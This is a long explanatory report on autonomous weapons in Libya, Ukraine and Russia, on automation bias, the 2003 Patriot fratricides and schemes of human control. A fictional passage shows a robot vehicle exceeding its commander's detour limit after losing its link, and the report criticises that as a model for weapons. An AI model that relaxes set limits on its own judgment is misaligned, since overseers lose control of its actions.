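Four weapons may have used image recognition to choose their own targets in combat: a Turkish drone in Libya in 2020, Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut in 2024, Russia's V2U from 2025, and a version of Russia's Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia in 2026. The physical evidence is strongest for the two Russian weapons, because Ukrainian specialists have recovered examples that carried a camera and a computer but no radio. The Libyan case is based on a few lines by UN investigators, and the Bakhmut case is based on one manufacturer's claim. Radar-seeking weapons such as the Harpy are older and home in on a radar transmission rather than interpreting an image.

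### Libya, 2020

In March 2021, the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting from a year earlier. Forces of the Tripoli government had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, and drones and loitering munitions then pursued and attacked the retreating convoys. Among these weapons, the panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel described it as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data link, and called this capability "fire, forget and find".

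The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or give evidence that one had picked its own target, although many newspapers took the episode to be the first killing by an autonomous weapon. Its sentence about the convoys mentioned remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so either could have done the damage. The manufacturer, STM, said in 2021 that the drone cannot attack until an operator selects a target. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, although it had also advertised the drone's onboard image recognition. Wreckage cannot settle the dispute, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or the software chose its target.

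### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024

The Ukrainian case became public in June 2026, two years after the event, when *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described a single test on the front near Bakhmut. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the ten quadcopters had no connection to an operator and sent back no video: "Everything it sees will be killed."

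According to InternetUA, the quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in an area people had set. That is much broader than an instruction to attack tanks. The software must still have had some way to tell a soldier or a truck from a tree, but Kokhanovskyy's published remarks don't explain what it was.

Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, which found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Even if each of those took a separate drone, about seven of the ten had no reported effect. InternetUA notes that it is unclear how the quadcopters compared with human pilots. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop.

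The whole case depends on Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't. Nobody has produced wreckage, footage or an exact date. Both armies were fighting hard for Chasiv Yar, so artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the same soldiers. Many outlets have covered the story, but they all repeat the same interview, so they don't corroborate it.

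Kokhanovskyy's account should be treated with caution because he sells drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomy. However, a maker inventing a success would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck. The test may well have happened, but public evidence doesn't show whether the drones caused those deaths.

### Russia's V2U, 2025

There is much more evidence about the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Khomenko describes what appears to be the same weapon in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*. Observers first noticed it in a few strikes on Sumy in February 2025 and later saw it on several fronts. Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U in June 2025. The OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* describes it as a drone that searches for and selects targets by itself.

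The fullest account of Russia's V2U drone is CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which draws on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. The attack version carries a warhead of up to 3 kg for 40 to 60 km. It flies low, measures its height with a laser and does not need satellite navigation. It runs a YOLO-family object detector on an Nvidia Jetson Orin. CSIS writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion instead of by category. This description is probably incomplete, because a standard YOLO detector assigns categories.

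The lack of a radio in later V2Us is the most important physical clue that they chose their own targets. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have controlled them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch. That alone does not prove they chose their targets, since a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no radio either. The case for onboard target selection also depends on the recognition software and on how the drones behaved.

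In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group. But drones recovered in the next two months still had the modems that were missing from later ones, so an operator may have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the group.

CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let six or seven fly together without radio, but it acknowledges that it inferred this from images. CSIS writes in its executive summary that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Its detailed account of the V2U is more definite, but the evidence supports the more cautious wording.

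### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap propeller aircraft made of foam and plywood. Russian volunteers first built it in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. An operator normally flies a Molniya by radio and locks it on to a target.

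Russia is thought to have begun test flights of an AI-guided version of the Molniya drone in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. On 1 July, InternetUA reported that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had confirmed an attack by a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Beskrestnov had seen the same arrangement in the V2U and called its appearance in the Molniya "a bad sign". On 3 July, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported his warning that Russia was now using such drones en masse in Zaporizhzhia. Drone detectors did not pick them up, presumably because the detectors rely on radio signals.

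Russia was also attacking petrol stations. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) lists them among the targets in south-eastern Ukraine on the night before 1 July.

On the morning of 6 July, about six drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia without transmitting anything. Their operators had sent one to a particular petrol station. According to the Ukrainian officials and forensic specialists whose findings *The New York Times* published in August, the drone's software was to choose exactly what to hit once the drone arrived. The developers had trained that software to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

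Before reaching a tank, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building in its path and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider. Early official reports, carried by the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, gave two dead and nine injured and placed the impact on the grounds of the petrol station. The later investigation placed it at the neighbouring building.

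### What people chose and what the drone chose

People chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, which put civilians in danger. They also decided which kinds of object the software would look for. The drone only had to select one object at the station and navigate to it.

Whether this makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. The drone fits the American definition if the target was a propane tank, because no person had selected one. But if the target was the petrol station, people had selected it and the drone chose only where to hit it. CSIS describes something similar in the upgraded Lancet, which reportedly steers for weak points on a vehicle. The Molniya had far less freedom than the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which could attack anything in their area.

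The deaths occurred because the drone hit a wall, not because it mistook one object for another. A drone flying to preset coordinates might have hit the wall too. A pilot watching the video could have seen the building in time to climb or turn, and might also have seen the people beneath it. The lack of a pilot probably mattered more here than the drone's ability to choose among the tanks.

A petrol station's tanks don't move, so a planner could have marked one on a satellite image before launch. Recognition may still have helped with aiming. Without satellite navigation, a drone's estimate of its own position may be off by many metres, and recognising a tank near the end of the flight would let it correct its course.

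### What investigators found and what they inferred

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of the AI-equipped Molniyas that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed a computer module in each. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. But Meduza points out that the *Times* article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone.

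Outsiders can therefore check the hardware of similar drones from photographs, but they have to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about the fatal drone. The officials say that its module was unencrypted and that specialists read the terrain images and code stored on it.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody could steer the drone or cancel the attack | Whether the drone chose a target or flew to a preset point |
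| Jetson Orin module and camera | The drone could run a recognition model | Which software was running during the flight |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by camera | Why it failed to avoid the building |
| Code that lists types of target | The software could search for propane tanks | Whether it had found one before the crash |

The code shows what the drone was built to do, and it is reasonable to infer that the drone was doing it when it crashed. A record of the detector's output in the last seconds could confirm or rule this out, but the evidence that Meduza lists includes no such record.

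Russia's intentions are harder to establish. The petrol station was very probably the intended destination, since Russian drones had attacked other petrol stations that week. Ukrainian officials describe the flights as tests. The small groups and unencrypted modules are consistent with that, though rushed production might also explain the lack of encryption. The target list suggests that somebody wanted the drone to hit propane tanks, where an explosion would endanger anyone nearby. It does not show whether the planners wanted to kill civilians or considered the station part of the army's fuel supply, a distinction that affects criminal responsibility.

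Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) went further, reporting that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim covers soldiers too, and V2Us may have killed some earlier. CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, but does not say how many there were or whether anyone died.

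### Most drones still attack what a person has chosen

The standard Molniya has only last-mile guidance. According to CSIS, its software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it. The software could not search a petrol station for a propane tank. Because every mass-produced Molniya carries some basic AI of this kind, readers usually can't tell from a report of an "AI drone" whether a person or the software chose the target.

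Lancet crews also select a target before handing over control. One operator described switching on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach and said it "takes over and does the job". Footage can make such drones look more independent than they are. ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer, says it has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way.

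*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, Carnegie, 2026) concludes that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war are far from autonomous. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which suggests that its drones still needed them. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated".

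Steckler also writes that all uncrewed systems still require at least one human pilot. That is too sweeping if the findings on the later V2Us are right. People still have to plan the route and launch the drone, but they can't pilot it without a radio.

With interceptors, too, an operator usually selects the incoming drone. Onboard software may steer the last part of the flight, and the operator can break off the attack while the link works. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Mistakes could still endanger friendly aircraft or people under falling debris, but the intended targets have nobody on board.

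### Ukraine's rules and its own tests

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It has also supported UN resolutions on the role of people in the use of force. Small Wars Journal's two accounts differ on whether the national rule prohibits all AI in the final stage of an interception or fully autonomous targeting at that stage. The second is more plausible, because the first would outlaw the last-mile guidance that Ukrainian forces use every day.

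A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that the unit's pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. This matches the Azov officer's account.

Ukraine's armed forces are nevertheless testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. In August, Meduza reported no known deaths from those attacks. These tests are consistent with the official policy only if "field" means regular use and excludes experiments on a real enemy. The policy may also change. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, officials said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

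### What slows adoption in the US military

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, but other obstacles hinder their widespread use. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts these into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Steckler draws on interviews, personal military experience and past programmes, so the study explains how each obstacle causes delay but does not measure which causes the most.

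Part of the technical problem is the limited computing power of small drones. Steckler estimates that the best detectors that run on edge devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A drone also has to distinguish working vehicles from destroyed ones, and fighters from civilians. More capable models that reason about a scene are still too slow on a small drone's computer.

Buying the drones is slow too. The Replicator programme began in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. The programme had no budget of its own and had to use the armed services' existing contracts. Committees from those services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its warhead.

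Before soldiers can use a new weapon, the Pentagon has to test it under realistic conditions. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after the contract, then spent six years in development and testing before it was cleared for operations. Ukraine has cut the approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone with a pilot who can compensate for its faults, but if a weapon chooses its own targets, soldiers may discover a fault when it hits the wrong people.

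The Pentagon reduced its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80% in 2025. Steckler argues that such cuts may slow adoption in the end, because officers avoid weapons they don't trust. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, one American warship captain put off installing an AI software update, unsure about relying on it in combat.

Some obstacles can be overcome quickly. LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract. This shows that the Pentagon can buy a cheap aircraft fast, but not that it could approve onboard target selection as quickly. Steckler expects that a major war against an equal opponent would weaken most of the eight barriers, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. In the meantime, commanders would still have to approve attacks, and American forces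 lack rules of engagement for weapons that make the final choice of target themselves.

### How common is onboard target selection?

As of August 2026, public evidence suggests that Russia regularly uses weapons that choose their own targets, but on a small scale. Ukraine reportedly tested such weapons at least once in 2024 and ran further tests in Crimea. Nobody has published a count of attacks. Beskrestnov's phrase "en masse" could describe dozens of drones or hundreds. If Russia sent one group of six every day, it would use about 180 a month, or 8% of the Molniya-2 launches reported for September 2025. Ukraine alone uses about 9,000 drones of all kinds every day, according to Steckler.

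Weapons could have chosen their own targets in combat more often than has been reported. The Bakhmut test stayed out of the news for two years, and a drone without a link leaves no video or operator's log. On 9 July 2026 a Russian drone hit another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN, which did not say how the drone was guided. Unless investigators recover the drone's computer after such a strike, they may never find out whether a pilot or the drone chose the target.

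Some sources also have reasons to exaggerate. Manufacturers want to sell autonomy, and Ukraine wants its allies to stop Western chips from reaching Russia. The Russian outlet Life.ru repeated Beskrestnov's warning about the Molniya as a sign of Russian industry's progress, but this doesn't independently confirm the claim, which came from one Ukrainian adviser.

Russia could quickly expand its use of the module, because it already builds Molniyas by the thousand and each module costs a few hundred dollars. Whether it does will depend partly on how often the drones hit their intended targets, for which there is no public figure.

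## Can a person control a weapon that acts faster than people react?

If a weapon finds and hits a target within two or three seconds, a person can't judge each attack. People can still control it by limiting beforehand what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits work at any speed, but somebody has to set them without knowing what the weapon will find. A person who has ten seconds or more can sometimes approve or stop an individual attack. But experiments and the record of the American Patriot missile system show that people may accept a computer's wrong answer even when they have time to object.

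### Reacting and judging

Pressing a button when a signal appears takes much less time than deciding whether an attack is right. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who clicked a mouse as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the equipment's delay. They knew what was coming, waited less than two seconds for it and had only one possible response. An operator who has watched empty fields for an hour would probably be slower.

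The time an operator needs to make a judgement depends on what they have to work out, which may include what the object is, which side it belongs to, whether its crew is surrendering and who is standing nearby. Experiments on military identification tend to set a time limit instead of measuring how long people need. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile.

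Identifying aircraft was difficult even in practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit. Cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point identified 77% correctly, while young civilians from nine countries identified 52%, about what they would have got by guessing. Ten seconds is plenty of time to react, but it may be too little for an untrained person to identify an aircraft, let alone decide whether to attack it.

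### How long is there to stop an attack?

The time available for a veto is roughly the distance at which the weapon recognises its target, divided by the weapon's closing speed. The last column below shows that time minus 0.48 seconds for a signal's round trip through a geostationary satellite and 0.23 seconds for pressing the button.

| Weapon | Recognition distance | Closing speed | Time to impact | Time left to judge |
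|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 300 m | 30 m/s | 10 s | 9.3 s |
| Attack drone with longer-range recognition | 1 km | 30 m/s | 33 s | 32.6 s |
| Interceptor | 300 m | 100 m/s | 3 s | 2.3 s |

An operator who is already watching the video has a fair chance of noticing a red cross on a vehicle's roof in nine seconds, but the chance is much smaller if they first have to turn from another screen and work out which drone sent the alert. Recognition at 1 km more than triples the time, but the extra seconds come when the target is smallest in the picture. In the interceptor's three seconds, a person could react to something obvious but could hardly weigh a doubtful case, so they have to make the real decision before launch.

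Designers can often lengthen these times. A quadcopter can hover and a loitering munition can circle, so either could be built to wait 30 seconds after choosing a target and show the operator its choice before attacking. The wait drains the battery and gives soldiers on the ground longer to shoot the drone down, but these drawbacks may be acceptable when the target is a parked tank. An interceptor chasing a missile can't wait at all. Machine speed is therefore often a design choice in attacks on ground targets, but missile defence usually requires it because the incoming weapon is so fast.

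### One operator and twenty drones

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each drone needs one decision a minute. If the requests arrive evenly, the operator has three seconds for each, with no time to rest or look at a map. If they arrive at random and the operator spends two seconds on each, a request waits about two seconds on average before the operator gets to it. At three seconds each, the queue of random requests would keep growing. If every decision took ten seconds, the longer limit in the aircraft experiment, the drones would need at least four operators.

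When attack decisions queue up because the operator is overloaded, the outcome depends on what the drones do when nobody answers. A drone that needs approval will hold its attack and may lose the target. If the operator has only a veto, the drone will attack without review. The screen and the number of staff may be the same in both cases.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) used simulations to estimate how many drones one person can handle. The estimate fell by up to 67% once it included the time drones spend waiting for attention. The main cause was operators losing track of the situation, rather than queues or the time needed to switch between drones. Under "management by exception", where the software acts unless the operator objects, the estimate still fell by 36%, for example from 20 drones per operator to about 13.

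Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a mission in which one person supervised a hundred vehicles. In one segment, 95% of the workload estimates were in the normal range, but the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers about 6.5 km in that time. If each vehicle had asked for one decision a minute, about 360 requests would have arrived during the overload. A low average workload therefore doesn't show that one person could handle requests to attack, because they would probably come in bursts when a swarm reaches an enemy column.

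The supervisor may also have another task. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who direct accompanying drones while flying their own aircraft. If a drone's software quickly gave the pilot a list of targets, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly included in it.

### Do people catch the computer's mistakes?

A human check is useful only if the person tends to disagree when the computer is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire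 a missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

The first experiment had 135 participants and the second 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answers 58% of the time in the first and 67% in the second. When it agreed, they almost never did. After disagreement, the share of correct answers dropped from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A humanlike face and voice made little difference, since people changed their answers 65% of the time even when a plain machine disagreed with them through text.

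Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not imitate military procedure. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy and had no way to check the robot's opinion, so it may have been reasonable to defer to it when their own memory was vague. Those who changed their answers had initially been less confident.

The aircraft experiment is closer to a check that an operator might carry out. It compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. After giving a first answer, participants received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could tell whether the advice was wrong by comparing the aircraft with a printed guide. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

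These rates are much lower than those in the robot experiments, partly because they include cases in which the wrong advice repeated a participant's own mistake. Being able to check the advice probably helped too. An operator with a sharp picture of a tank is in a position like the cadets'. If the target is only eight pixels long, the operator is closer to the people trying to remember a symbol, and may rely on the computer's label to decide.

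The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't prove it, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

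The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This is poor evidence that operators would ignore good warnings, because the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The experiment also could not test what happens when the computer gives no warning at all, as when a detector misses an ambulance.

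### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision in combat involve Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this mode was unsuitable for lower, busier skies, where a radar track could be many things.

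In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification system, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide, but nobody measured how long a sound judgement would have taken.

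The Patriot crew had a minute, six times as long as the drone operator has in the 300-metre example, but they had little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification system had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the few Iraq might have had. The British inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

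Commanders then tried to add a human check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the automatic mode could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that this would also release a shot because the batteries were still in automatic mode. One battery fired immediately. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

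Having more people involved did not provide an independent check either. A 2004 *Washington Post* report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says military investigators found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by the United States and its allies during the 30 days of fighting. The Patriots misidentified two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. But because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The same rare-target problem affects image detectors, and here it arose with trained crews at the controls.

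In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) puts much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Designers left operators the tasks the computer could not handle, without checking whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer confused different kinds of aircraft and missile, but the training courses concentrated on drills and did not cover this. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

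After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistake less likely, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. The rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, and luckily no more missiles came.

### Why missile defences are different

Warships face the same shortage of time. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 27 km away. At 300 metres a second, the missile reaches the ship about 90 seconds later. The crew needs most of that time to detect it, identify it and try longer-range defences. A close-in weapon such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, fires in roughly the last two kilometres, which the missile crosses in under seven seconds. If eight missiles arrived together, an operator approving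 each shot would have less than a second per missile.

Navies therefore let these guns fire automatically when they expect an attack, with a person on the loop who can switch them off. Despite the Patriot accidents, Hawley accepts this arrangement for large missile attacks, because operators could be overwhelmed or might hold the system back too much. The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it called for more operator control.

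A warship's anti-missile gun is easier to supervise than a drone searching for vehicles or people on land. Very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at 300 metres a second just above the waves, while many civilian lorries look like military ones. Nobody is on board an incoming missile, so a correct hit kills no one directly. If the gun doesn't fire, the crew may die within seconds. A drone that doesn't attack a lorry it can't clearly identify may lose a military advantage, but it seldom faces such an immediate threat.

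The crew of a ship or battery is also close to its weapon, so a jammer can't easily cut the connection to the off switch. They can turn on automatic mode for a few minutes when they know an attack is coming. A drone searching 100 km away may have neither a reliable link nor a supervisor who knows what has happened in the area since launch. The long use of automatic guns at sea is therefore weak evidence that a similar arrangement would be safe on land.

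Letting people overrule the machine doesn't always help. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine Army and Navy air-defence accidents and failures in Tesla cars and airliners. They call for better training, design and procedures, because having a person in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard.

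### Limits set before launch

Some forms of control don't require fast human reactions. The crew can set the weapon's limits in advance, when there is time to think, and the onboard software then applies them at machine speed.

| Form of control | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Attacks on kinds of object that the crew left out | Recognition errors, or an attack on a crew that is surrendering |
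| Area | Attacks outside the boundary, if the drone knows its position | Harm to people who enter the area |
| Duration | Attacks based on very old information | Harm from changes within the period |
| Number of attacks | Endless repetition of an error | The first error |
| Working abort | An attack that somebody sees is wrong in time | An attack after the link fails, or one that nobody is watching |
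| Safe default when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can call off | Errors while the link works |

A narrow target profile is most useful when the target has no civilian equivalent. "Tank" is a safer category than "lorry" because hardly any civilians drive tanks. Leaving people out of the profile stops the drone from selecting them as targets, though they can still die beside a vehicle it attacks. The profile also depends on accurate detection, since a rule against attacking buses won't protect passengers if the model mislabels their bus.

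Limits on a drone's search area and search time work together. Suppose a crew has just checked a wood and the roads around it. In half an hour, a car travelling at 60 km/h could arrive from 30 km away, but in five minutes it could come from no farther than 5 km, so far fewer people could turn up unexpectedly during a five-minute search. A shorter search also gives the drone less time to find anything, so armies may be tempted to allow longer searches when targets are scarce, which is also when a higher share of detections is false. A false satellite-navigation signal can also weaken the area limit by causing the drone to miscalculate where the boundary lies.

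A limit on the number of attacks matters more for a swarm than for a single drone that destroys itself when it attacks, because drones running the same model share its faults and can repeat the same mistake. If the drones can count one another's attacks, a rule that allows two attacks and then requires a person to inspect the results would limit the swarm to two mistaken attacks before that inspection, but it wouldn't make the first attack more likely to be right.

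An abort button is useful only if the communications link works, someone is watching and there is enough time to act. Patriot operators can destroy an interceptor in flight. After a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not destroyed the interceptor. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crew had acted as the Army had trained them to. Engineers should therefore test an abort function with ordinary, tired operators and realistic warnings before counting it as a safeguard.

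The safe default covers cases where the abort can't work. If an armed drone loses its link while searching for targets, it stops searching or returns. This is the only limit in the table that fully compensates for the loss of the supervisor, and it does so by giving up the attack. A unit that buys drones to keep attacking under jamming will be reluctant to use it.

### Three ideas of control and one jammed drone

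"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to identify four common elements. Operators must understand the weapon and the situation, they must have the means and time to intervene, the weapon must be predictable and well tested, and somebody must be accountable for it throughout its life. People who accept all four can still disagree about when a human must make the decision.

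To compare the main positions, imagine a drone searching a wood for tanks when a jammer cuts its link to its operator. Its detector finds a tank, and an ambulance has stopped next to the tank.

Supporters of requiring human approval for every attack would have the drone break off, because nobody has approved this tank. Both the tank and the ambulance would survive. But if the pilot had marked the tank before the ambulance arrived, last-mile guidance would still hit them both. Requiring approval prevents the drone from choosing its own targets, but it protects people near a target only if the approval comes shortly before the strike or the scene doesn't change afterward.

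If control means setting limits in advance, the drone may attack when the tank fits the target profile and the area, time and number of attacks are within those limits. The ambulance doesn't fit the profile but is close enough to be destroyed anyway. The crew could add a rule against attacking when another vehicle or a person is within 50 metres, but the rule works only if the system detects them. This view of control is easiest to defend at sea or in an empty desert, where the limits exclude most of the things that could go wrong, and harder to defend in a town, where they exclude much less.

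In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) developed a version of this idea called advance control directives. Much as patients write instructions about their future medical care, people decide beforehand what the system may do in a range of situations, so responsibility for its actions can be traced to them. Devitt also describes the stricter position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene in time and deactivate them, and it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The jammed drone would fail that standard even though it is looking only for tanks, because nobody can now intervene.

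Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" in a different sense, based on mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them work out how. In their view, constant control removes the advantages of autonomy and fails when the communications link is lost. They think a machine should instead act within the commander's intent, and that the military unit as a whole, with its training, rules and chain of responsibility, should provide the accountability.

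In a fictional example, a robot vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without permission. The commander approves the detour afterwards because it served the purpose of saving the soldier's life.

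That is probably the right choice for an ambulance, but it is a worrying model for a weapon. The vehicle relaxed one of its limits because the link had failed, which made the journey slightly longer. An armed drone that did the same might search beyond its boundary or attack a lorry because it couldn't find a tank, and later approval could not undo the strike. The commander's intent would have to be expressed as fixed limits wherever people could be killed, which brings the idea close to Devitt's.

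The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker for the drones now in combat. A soldier told to stop the tanks without harming civilians can recognise what the ambulance means for that order, but a detector that returns boxes, labels and scores has no representation of the order's purpose. More capable models might apply such an instruction better. However, Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central part of mission command, does not carry over to machines, and that how well a machine can interpret intent depends on the situation. The commander of the drone above the wood would have had to foresee the ambulance and write a rule for it, or make the drone stop searching when it lost contact.

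## Does deciding faster win wars, and does it make them harder to stop?

Deciding faster helps an armed force when the decision is the slowest step and there is little time to hit a target or stop a threat, as when a missile is about to hit a ship. It helps much less when the force is short of aircraft, targets or a workable political aim. In 2026, software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, but the war was still going on almost nine months later. Speed could also make a war harder to stop if automated forces on two sides answered each other's attacks before leaders could intervene. No known war has escalated this way, so the evidence comes from war games, simulations and a comparison with the stock market.

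### Why armies want to decide first

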